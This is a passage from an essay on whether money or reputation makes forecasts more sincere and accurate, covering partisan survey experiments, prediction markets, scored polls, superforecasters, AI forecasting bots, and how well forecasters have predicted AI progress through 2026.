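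Questions about the future largely avoid the problem, because nobody yet knows the correct answer. The inflation forecasts of Rholes and Wabitsch are therefore better evidence of insincerity than the earlier quizzes, and Graham's result is better evidence against it. Malka and Adelman describe another such test, in which researchers asked Americans in April 2020 to predict that month's number of confirmed COVID-19 cases. Democrats expected more cases than Republicans did, and payment did not narrow the gap. In the same survey, though, payment greatly narrowed the partisan gap in predictions of how many people would approve of Trump's handling of the pandemic.

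Paying forecasters for agreeing with a panel of experts would give those who wanted the money a reason to predict the panel's opinion, whatever they thought of the risk themselves.

People also seem to be more sincere about the subjects they argue about most. Early experiments found modest partisan gaps on subjects such as the size of the federal debt. The political scientists Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about more contested subjects, such as climate change and voter fraud, where the gaps without payment were often between 30 and 50 percentage points. Payment reduced these gaps by about a third. On questions about COVID-19, neither 25 cents nor $1 reduced the gap. In a separate experiment with larger stakes than usual, between 66% and 78% of the partisan gap remained when people were paid. It did not shrink further when people could skip any statement they were unsure of without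 losing money, which suggests that they were confident in their wrong answers.

People who changed their answers for money had not necessarily been lying before. Prior and colleagues suggest that a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may assume it is high because a Republican is president. She believes her answer but hasn't thought much about it. In their 2008 survey, respondents typically spent 9 seconds on the introductory screen when it didn't mention accuracy, 22 when it asked for accuracy and 30 when it offered money. Payment may therefore lead people to think harder about their answers as well as report their beliefs more honestly. Either effect would count as a success for Tabarrok's tax.

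More sincere answers are not necessarily more accurate. *Less Partisan but No More Competent* describes an experiment in which Americans and Israelis sorted political statements into facts and opinions. It reports that insincere answers inflated the differences between political opponents by about 50 to 60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. Asking some preliminary questions first reduced these answers, but people did not sort the statements significantly more accurately. Some had known the right answer but given the partisan one, while others had given the right answer only because it was the partisan one and got it wrong when they answered sincerely.

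A stake also has less effect when one person's answer rarely decides the outcome. In an experiment that Malka and Adelman describe, participants could earn money for correct answers to political questions. The party gap was about 5 percentage points when each person was paid for her own answers, and about 13 when people voted in groups and were paid only if a majority was right. A member of a large committee that publishes a joint forecast of AI risk is in a similar position to the group voters, since a slightly slanted vote will rarely change the result.

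A sincere answer is not always the best guide to what someone will do. In the 2008 survey by Bullock and colleagues, respondents whose factual answers leaned towards the Democrats were more likely to favour Barack Obama for president. This link was more than 40% weaker among people paid for correct answers. Malka and Adelman infer that the unpaid answers better captured the loyalties that drive political behaviour. By the same reasoning, the speeches of an AI company's head might be a better guide to what the company will do than his bets, even if the bets might show more about what he believes.

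### When other people's opinion is the stake

Psychologists have studied reputation mostly as accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify one's views to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review of this research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that the effect of accountability depends heavily on the audience. People who know what their audience thinks tend to shift their stated views towards it. People who don't know are more likely to examine the evidence on several sides and look for flaws in their own reasoning, because they can't tell which objections they will have to answer.

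Lerner and Tetlock add that the audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy, and more concerned with how people reached a conclusion than with whether it is the desired one. People also need to know, before they make up their minds, that they will be held accountable, because someone who has already committed to a position usually responds to scrutiny by defending it harder. These conditions are difficult to meet in public arguments about AI. A company's spokesman knows what investors hope to hear, and a campaigner who has warned of catastrophe for years knows what her supporters expect. The herding model in the previous section also predicts conformity, but in that model experts conform to look skilled rather than agreeable.

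A more recent experiment compared the two kinds of motive. Psychologists showed 998 American adults true and false political headlines and asked which were accurate. They paid one group up to $1 for judging correctly. Another group could earn up to $1 by identifying the headlines that members of their own party would like, much as people do on social media. A third group could earn money for both tasks, and a fourth received no bonus. Each person's score was the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones they accepted.

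People without a bonus scored 2.02 on average, and people paid for accuracy scored 3.01. People paid to guess what their party would like scored 1.78, but chance could explain the difference from the unpaid group. People paid for both scored 2.42, which was not reliably better than no payment. Thinking about their party's tastes removed much of the benefit of being paid to be right. It also made them more willing to share headlines that suited their party, whether true or false.

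The same team found in other experiments that paying people for accuracy reduced their bias towards their own party's headlines by about 30%, mostly because they believed more of the true headlines that favoured the other side. The team also tried appealing to reputation instead of offering money. They told participants that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms a person's standing, and promised to show them their accuracy at the end. This raised the share of true headlines favouring the other side that participants believed from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for those offered money. But it did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

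A reputation for truthfulness can encourage lying if the audience has no independent way of checking. In another experiment, American social media users learned the correct answer to a political question and then chose what to tell another person, taking into account that person's existing beliefs. Those who were paid if the other person rated them as truthful told the truth less often than those who weren't, because a false message that matched the listener's politics was more likely to seem true. A commentator on AI whose followers judge his honesty long before his forecasts resolve has much the same incentive.

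Employers are also an influential audience. Share analysts forecast companies' profits under their own names, and anyone can check the forecasts within months, so reputation should keep them about as honest as any forecaster. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage firms between 1983 and 2000 and recorded who moved to more or less prestigious firms. Accurate analysts had better careers, but among equally accurate analysts, the more optimistic ones were more likely to move to a more prestigious firm.

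Many of these firms also earned fees by helping companies sell shares, and optimistic forecasts made the shares easier to sell. When analysts covered companies whose shares their employer had helped sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. The same was true of analysts in general during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Hong and Kubik's evidence does not establish that anyone lied, since firms may have promoted people who were naturally optimistic.

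Fame does not seem to guarantee good forecasts either. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The experts whom the media sought out most tended to be less accurate and more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock argues that journalists and audiences prefer experts who interpret everything through one big idea and state their conclusions firmly, while experts who draw on many ideas and qualify their forecasts are more accurate but less entertaining. He promised the experts anonymity, so they had little reason to perform for an audience. Their overconfidence was probably sincere, and paying them to say what they believed would not have corrected it.

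## Are forecasts backed by money more accurate than scored forecasts without it?

Honest forecasters can still be badly wrong, as Tetlock's pundits often were. Supporters of betting claim that it makes forecasts more accurate as well as more sincere. According to *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), a prediction market rewards traders for revealing what they think, rewards them for finding information, and combines their opinions into one price. A prediction poll, in which people state probabilities directly, can do the same by rewarding accuracy with rank or prizes and combining the answers with a formula.

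A fair comparison uses both methods to forecast the same events on the same days, because some events are much easier to predict than others and most get easier as they approach. Ideally, the people using one method would be similar to those using the other. Few comparisons meet all these conditions, and several come from companies that sell one of the methods.

### Real money against play money

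In the autumn of 2003, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues followed two websites that listed the same contracts on American football games. On TradeSports, a betting exchange, people traded with their own money. NewsFutures gave each new trader a small balance of points and topped up anyone who ran low. The traders with the most points could bid them for a few prizes worth several hundred dollars. For 208 games, the researchers recorded the last price on each site before noon on game day.

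The two sites were about equally accurate. On TradeSports, which used real money, the favourite's average price was 65.1 cents on the dollar, and favourites won 65.9% of the time. On NewsFutures, which used play money, the figures were 65.6 and 66.8%. The average probability that traders gave to the losing team was 43.9% with real money and 43.6% with play money, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

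Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Money gives people a stronger reason to do research, but it also gives more influence to traders who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as an inheritance. On a play-money site, traders can only become rich by forecasting well. Some NewsFutures traders had 20,000 times their starting balance, so the site's prices gave extra weight to people with good track records.

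A benefit from money was hard to detect in football, though, because newspapers and broadcasters cover the teams so thoroughly that a motivated trader has little left to discover. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest against 1,947 people, and the contest's average prediction gave the losing team a 44.3% chance of winning, barely worse than either market. Two of the four researchers had a business interest, since Emile Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures and Brian Galebach for the company behind the contest.

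On events outside sport, real-money markets have been significantly more accurate than play-money ones. Deimer and Poblete (2010), in *Real-Money vs. Play-Money Forecasting Accuracy in Online Prediction Markets*, avoided comparing different exchanges by studying iPredict, which offered both kinds of contract. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance, and the play-money traders had apparently been forecasting easier events. Among contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

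The same problem affects a more recent comparison. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyses 1,141 markets on Hypermind, the play-money exchange that published the report. Hypermind gives everyone the same starting balance and never tops it up, so poor forecasters lose their influence, and the best share a few thousand euros a year. Hypermind's average Brier score halfway through each market's life was 0.119, compared with 0.165 on Polymarket and 0.199 on Kalshi for samples of broadly similar markets.

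Polymarket and Kalshi listed more sport, where their scores were worst. Adjusting for the mix of subjects improved their scores to 0.155 and 0.151. The individual questions and the years they covered still differed, and Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three exchanges are in the same range. His method may also overstate Hypermind's accuracy. When a market had many possible winners, he scored each one as a separate yes-or-no question, and a long list of outsiders priced at 2% produces many nearly perfect scores.

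The iPredict result is the best evidence that real money improves accuracy when the forecasts cover the same events. But a well-run play-money market may be only slightly less accurate, and a company or government agency can run one without asking its staff to gamble.

### Markets against scored polls

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, which used its volunteers to compare forecasting methods.

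Atanasov and colleagues (2017) report the largest of these experiments in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. This matters because people who choose to trade may know or care more than people who answer surveys. The groups forecast 261 events over two seasons. Traders competed on play-money earnings and poll members on Brier scores, so the experiment compared two ways of collecting opinions and did not test the effect of real money.

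In both seasons the market price was more accurate than a simple average of the poll's answers. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent answers and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for its usual errors. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, measured how much each adjustment contributed. In the tournament's third year, 535 volunteers traded on 113 yes-or-no questions. Before each order, they had to state how likely they thought the event was, so the same people produced both a market price and a poll from the same information. Those who took part in at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card regardless of their performance.

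Dana and colleagues add up the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score used so far, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. On that scale the results were:

| Forecast | Average Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.249 |
| Recent beliefs, weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Recent, weighted and moved away from 50% | 0.210 |
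| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the market price and the final poll | 0.210 |

The simple average did badly partly because it gave old answers as much weight as new ones. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and answers from the first week could not reflect later events.

Next, the researchers weighted people by their Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. They gave the worst forecaster a weight of 0.1 and the best a weight of 1, then raised each weight to the fourth power. Someone with an initial weight of 0.5 therefore counted one-sixteenth as much as the best forecaster, and the worst counted one ten-thousandth as much. This step made the poll more accurate than the market price.

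Finally, they moved the combined forecast away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Suppose ten people each have a different piece of evidence for an event, and each alone would put its chance at 70%. Somebody who had all ten pieces would be more confident than that, but the average of their answers is still 70%. Dana and colleagues replaced each average p with

p²/(p² + (1 − p)²),

which turns 70% into about 84%. They set all these adjustments using the previous year's data, so they did not tailor them to the questions they were testing.

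The final poll's lead over the market was small, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and could have been chance. But the average of price and poll beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, which is very unlikely to be luck. Traders evidently had information that the price did not fully reflect.

But the traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so the poll partly reflected that price. Tetlock and Mellers, who co-wrote the paper, also had an interest in the result because they founded Good Judgment Inc., which sells forecasts made by selected people without a market.

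### Choosing people by their record

The extreme form of weighting by past accuracy is to keep only the best forecasters. *Crowd prediction systems*, a later paper by Atanasov, Witkowski, Mellers and Tetlock, tested this using about 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from all four years of the tournament. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked for a competing team, summarises the paper in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on Overcoming Bias.

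The paper included a kind of market that Hanson designed, in which a program always offers to trade and moves the price after each purchase. On an ordinary exchange, a trader can buy only if someone else wants to sell. In Hanson's market, a trader who raises the price from p to q gains b × ln(q/p) points if the event happens and loses b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) points if it doesn't, where b is a number the organiser chooses. If b is 100, a trader who raises the price from 50% to 70% gains about 34 points if the event happens and loses about 51 if it doesn't. Each trader in effect receives a proper score for how much she improved on the previous forecast, so this kind of market is also a form of track-record scoring.

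Hanson reports that his design was more accurate than an ordinary exchange, mainly when there were few traders, and about as accurate as the best poll formula. Moving prices away from 50% also made the markets more accurate. The largest improvement in accuracy, about 14 to 18%, came from taking the most accurate 2% of participants in one year and using only their forecasts in later years. It made no difference whether the researchers had found those people through a market or a poll.

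Hanson accepts that this is good advice for a manager who can ask 1,300 people 150 questions over four years and trusts a subordinate to pick the best of them. But he is interested in markets that could settle public disputes about law, policy or science, where people distrust each other's motives. Somebody has to decide who qualifies as elite, and he expects interest groups to pressure whoever decides.

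He illustrates this by imagining a stock market open only to the winners of a trading contest. Contestants might cheat by secretly paying for winning trades. The winners would also earn less, because skilled speculators now profit mostly from less skilled ones. With smaller profits, they would do less to correct prices. He recommends keeping public markets open to as many people as possible. A commenter on his post adds that an open market is needed to find the best 2%.

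If a government tied AI regulation to a panel's estimate of the risk, AI companies and campaigners would both try to influence which forecasters sat on the panel. Choosing forecasters by their published scores would leave the two sides less to argue about than letting a committee choose, but they could still dispute which past questions should count toward the scores.

### Large markets with real money

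In October and November 2024, real-money exchanges and forecasters with no money at stake disagreed about Donald Trump's chance of winning the US presidential election. Just before the vote, exchanges such as Polymarket put it at about 60%, while Metaculus, the mostly play-money market Manifold and the statistician Nate Silver put it at about 50%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Trump won, and the exchanges got much of the credit.

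The post argues that Trump's victory should hardly change anyone's opinion of Polymarket and Metaculus. Its author had been 90% sure that Metaculus was right and Polymarket wrong. Metaculus gave Trump a 50% chance and Polymarket gave him 60%, so by Bayes' rule that confidence should fall only to (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 88%.

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) scored eight forecasters on each day of the campaign's last month. Polymarket had the best average Brier score, at 0.166. The Betfair betting exchange, British bookmakers and Kalshi followed with scores between 0.176 and 0.185. The three leading statistical models, which used opinion polls, scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as a constant forecast of 50%. All of these scores come from thirty days of forecasts of one event.

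The markets also beat the models in the seven most closely contested states, where Polymarket scored 0.167, Kalshi scored 0.182, and the two models that covered those states scored 0.213 and 0.230. A polling error in the same direction in every state makes a model wrong in all of them, so the seven races are not independent tests. In nineteen Senate races, Kalshi and Polymarket both scored 0.090, and FiveThirtyEight's model was close behind at 0.094.

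FiveThirtyEight did much better than Kalshi in the 24 House of Representatives districts with Kalshi contracts, scoring 0.192 against 0.241 (lower is better). Traders had put only $236,000 into all 24, compared with about $10 million in the Senate contracts. Crane and Strumpf suspect that too little money was at stake for anyone to bother correcting the prices, though they concede that six days of trading is a small sample.

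The study's records of individual trades, supplied by the exchanges Kalshi and PredictIt, give better evidence of what money does. Of Kalshi's election traders, 86% were men and half were under 30. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. On PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, registered Democrats placed 36% of their 2016 presidential bets on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. As in the survey experiments, people with little at stake tended to act as partisans.

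In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) reached a less favorable conclusion about the same election. They examined more than 2,500 political markets over the final five weeks and found that 93% of those on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt, which had the tightest limits on money, therefore did best on this measure, although Crane and Strumpf found it less accurate than its larger rivals on the presidential race.

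Much of the conflict comes from differences in the questions. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), by a colleague of Clinton and Huang, explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket also sold contracts on trivia, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. After allowing for the type of question, Clinton and Huang found no significant difference between Kalshi and Polymarket, but PredictIt was still more accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than markets of the same type with less trading, which is evidence against the idea that accuracy rises steadily with the money at stake.

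They also found signs that traders left obvious pricing mistakes uncorrected. A contract on Harris and one on Trump should together have cost $1, but on 62 of the 65 days before the election they did not. Before fees, anyone could in principle have profited from the difference.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) checked calibration across 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were consistently too close to 50%, especially long before the event. A Kalshi political contract that cost 70 cents a week before it settled had about an 83% chance of paying out. Short-term weather prices were too far from 50%, and contracts at 75 cents paid out only about 69% of the time. On Kalshi, large political trades were made at prices even closer to 50% than small ones, though the evidence for this on Polymarket was weak.

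Le's correction for political prices has the same form as Dana and colleagues' formula for polls, but with a power of about 1.8 instead of 2. So some of the polls' advantage came from an adjustment that anyone could make to a market price. A reader who uses a political price without this correction will usually be too cautious.

Individual prices can miss in the other direction. In August 2026, a candidate in Wisconsin lost after Kalshi's traders had put her chance of winning at 95%. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Kalshi's founders replied, "5% is not 0%." Tetlock and Gardner defended the Supreme Court forecast in the same way, but this defense would be equally true after any miss.

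### Superforecasters against markets

In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared Polymarket with Good Judgment's panel of superforecasters, whom the company selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. Both forecast whether interest rates would be raised, held or cut at 25 meetings of the American, European, British and Japanese central banks. The panel's average Brier score was 0.102 and Polymarket's was 0.126, about 24% worse. The panel also had the better score on 76% of the 1,756 days for which both had forecasts.

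Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the panel's forecasts. The 1,756 days cover only 25 meetings, and one surprising decision affects every forecast made for that meeting, so there are far fewer independent tests than days. The comparison also leaves out meetings that Polymarket did not cover. Panel members could look up Polymarket's prices before answering, but traders generally could not see the panel's forecasts.

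Still, a similar result comes from outside the company and involves much larger sums. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes a Financial Times analysis in which superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures prices in predicting American interest-rate decisions in 2024 and 2025. Investors also buy futures as insurance, so the prices are not pure forecasts. But banks and funds have a great deal to gain by getting the prices right, and a small group without a financial stake did better.

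These comparisons suggest that knowing who has been right before can improve accuracy more than having everyone bet. They do not show that money is useless, because they compare a selected group with a market that anyone can join. Nobody has separated the effects of selection and money by randomly assigning superforecasters either to bet substantial sums of their own or only to receive scores.

### Forecasters with nothing to lose

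AI forecasting systems show how accurate forecasts can be without any stake, since a program does not lose money or a career when it is wrong. Its developer might, and companies that sell AI forecasts gain from reports that their systems match the best humans.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI model on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the model. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's work on the subject, gives the superforecasters' score as 0.081. Several developers had already claimed to match superforecasters, but they had tested their systems on questions whose answers were known. Such tests can give misleading results if the answers leak into a system's training data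 or search results, and the review treats them as unreliable.

By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions drawn from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the results point more to parity than to an AI lead.

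Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that test worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and revise often. It also raises the problem of copying, since ForecastBench showed forecasters the current market price for each market question, and one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment competes with the AI systems for customers, but outsiders can check the objection.

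In August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market prices for the same questions in *The Copier Line*. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after Dominus corrected for the few entries that would look good by luck in 527 comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to being significantly more accurate. On the 57 market questions that had resolved from their 2024 round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100 (lower is better).

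Dominus also shows how much the price helps models. The institute runs its own models on the same questions with and without it, and grades them on an index where 100 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

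So part of the accuracy of AI forecasts on these questions came from people, some of whom had money at stake. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found something similar when it tested an AI system on American interest-rate decisions. The system was about as accurate as the market, and according to its explanation of one forecast, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." A forecaster that mostly repeats the market price is useful to someone who wants a number, but much less useful for finding out when the market is wrong. It also has no price to repeat on questions without a market.

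Metaculus runs a contest between bots and a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Because the score is based on the logarithm of the probabilities, −20 means roughly that the bots gave the eventual outcome a probability 18% lower than the Pros did.

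The gap has since almost disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. The summer score is far from statistically significant. Pros still took the top four individual places, but only six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten positions. Those standings were not final, and de Neufville works with a company that makes one of the bots. A year earlier he wrote that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

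Selection matters for AI systems as it does for people. The bots' summer score of −0.26 came from a team of the ten best. Wilson's combined forecast from all 274 bots in the contest finished 12 points behind the Pros.

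## How well have scored forecasters predicted AI?

Superforecasters got that label by accurately forecasting world politics, where forecasters often do well by expecting little to change. AI has changed fast, so a good record in politics might not carry over.

### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, and the others were specialists in these subjects, whom the organisers called domain experts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more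 accurate.

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. Four of them measured AI progress. Three used standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth concerned when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that occurred:

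| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results went the same way, and the superforecasters, who have the better record elsewhere, were further off on every one. A single unlikely result would prove little. But the same surge in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

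Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may be due as much to optimism about technology as to knowledge of the subject.

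Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom 3%.

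Individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

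The organisers had also hoped to learn whose opinions about the distant future deserve trust. If the most accurate participants had consistently given higher or lower estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 than the others did, readers would have had some reason to lean towards their view. The organisers sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero.

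This is a weak test, because the participants differed little in accuracy and most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Metaculus and the prize money

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus for a forecasting tournament with cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 had resolved. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, because forecasters' errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

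Prieto doubts that some questions in the second group measured AI progress at all. One was about a ranking of supercomputers, many of which run scientific simulations and some of which lack the chips used for AI.

Metaculus scored these forecasts with a logarithmic rule. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over the whole permitted range gets 0. Even with the prizes, the crowd averaged only 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all the site's numerical questions. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less careful work. Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.77 in an earlier, smaller series, but that average covers only 11 numerical questions.

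Critics calculated a Brier score of 0.237 for Metaculus's yes-or-no questions about AI and called this close to chance (0.25). Metaculus replied that the figure came from a small subset of the questions. On all 64 resolved questions, its crowd scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result away from 50%, scored 0.182, so past accuracy was of some use in predicting AI.

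But on the 88 numerical questions, the weighted forecast did slightly worse than the plain one. Metaculus found that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it scored worst, so making its forecasts bolder added to the error. Metaculus was defending its own product, but it also published a calculation showing that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time, which limits how much anyone can conclude from its record.

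### Newsletter readers forecast 2025

At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast the coming year. The 421 people who took part were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed their median forecasts with the AI Digest and another group:

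| Measure | At the start | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
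| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people had no special record as forecasters, yet they predicted benchmark scores much better than the superforecasters did in 2022. Their task was easier, because they were looking only one year ahead and a new OpenAI model had just raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. They underestimated revenue by almost half. Many had assumed that it would double or triple in a year, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

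The Cybench forecasts were wrong partly because forecasters misjudged how honest companies would be. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores in a hacking contest, since these would bring scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway.

Other questions depended on how OpenAI rated its own models, so the company could prevent them from being settled by changing its rating system. The forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. They gave a 40% chance of the same change for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's minds. OpenAI then dropped that category, and the question was never settled.

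Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree that benchmark scores will rise steeply but disagree about how much the scores mean for ordinary work. A year of scored benchmark forecasts cannot show who is right about that.

### The expert panel and the length of tasks

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts questions every month to more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. Asking the same people repeatedly lets the institute see whether they change their minds.

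In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AI models' time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to complete software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to each model's results to predict its chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish tasks of that length.

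When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* acknowledges that AI had already come within the range of the panel's forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

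The panel's figures are close to what the older trend implies. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), the METR researchers who introduced the measure with colleagues, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though growth might have sped up in 2024. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, a seven-month doubling time gives about 3.5 hours at the end of December, and a four-month doubling time gives about 6.4 hours.

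Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he forecast six hours as a panel member. In October he judged that figure to be on track.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would be between 7 and 14 hours at the end of December, depending on whether one counts from the April baseline or the May result. The panel's medians would then be too low by a factor of two to four.

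METR's time horizons are themselves uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them while allowing for errors in the estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make any single horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

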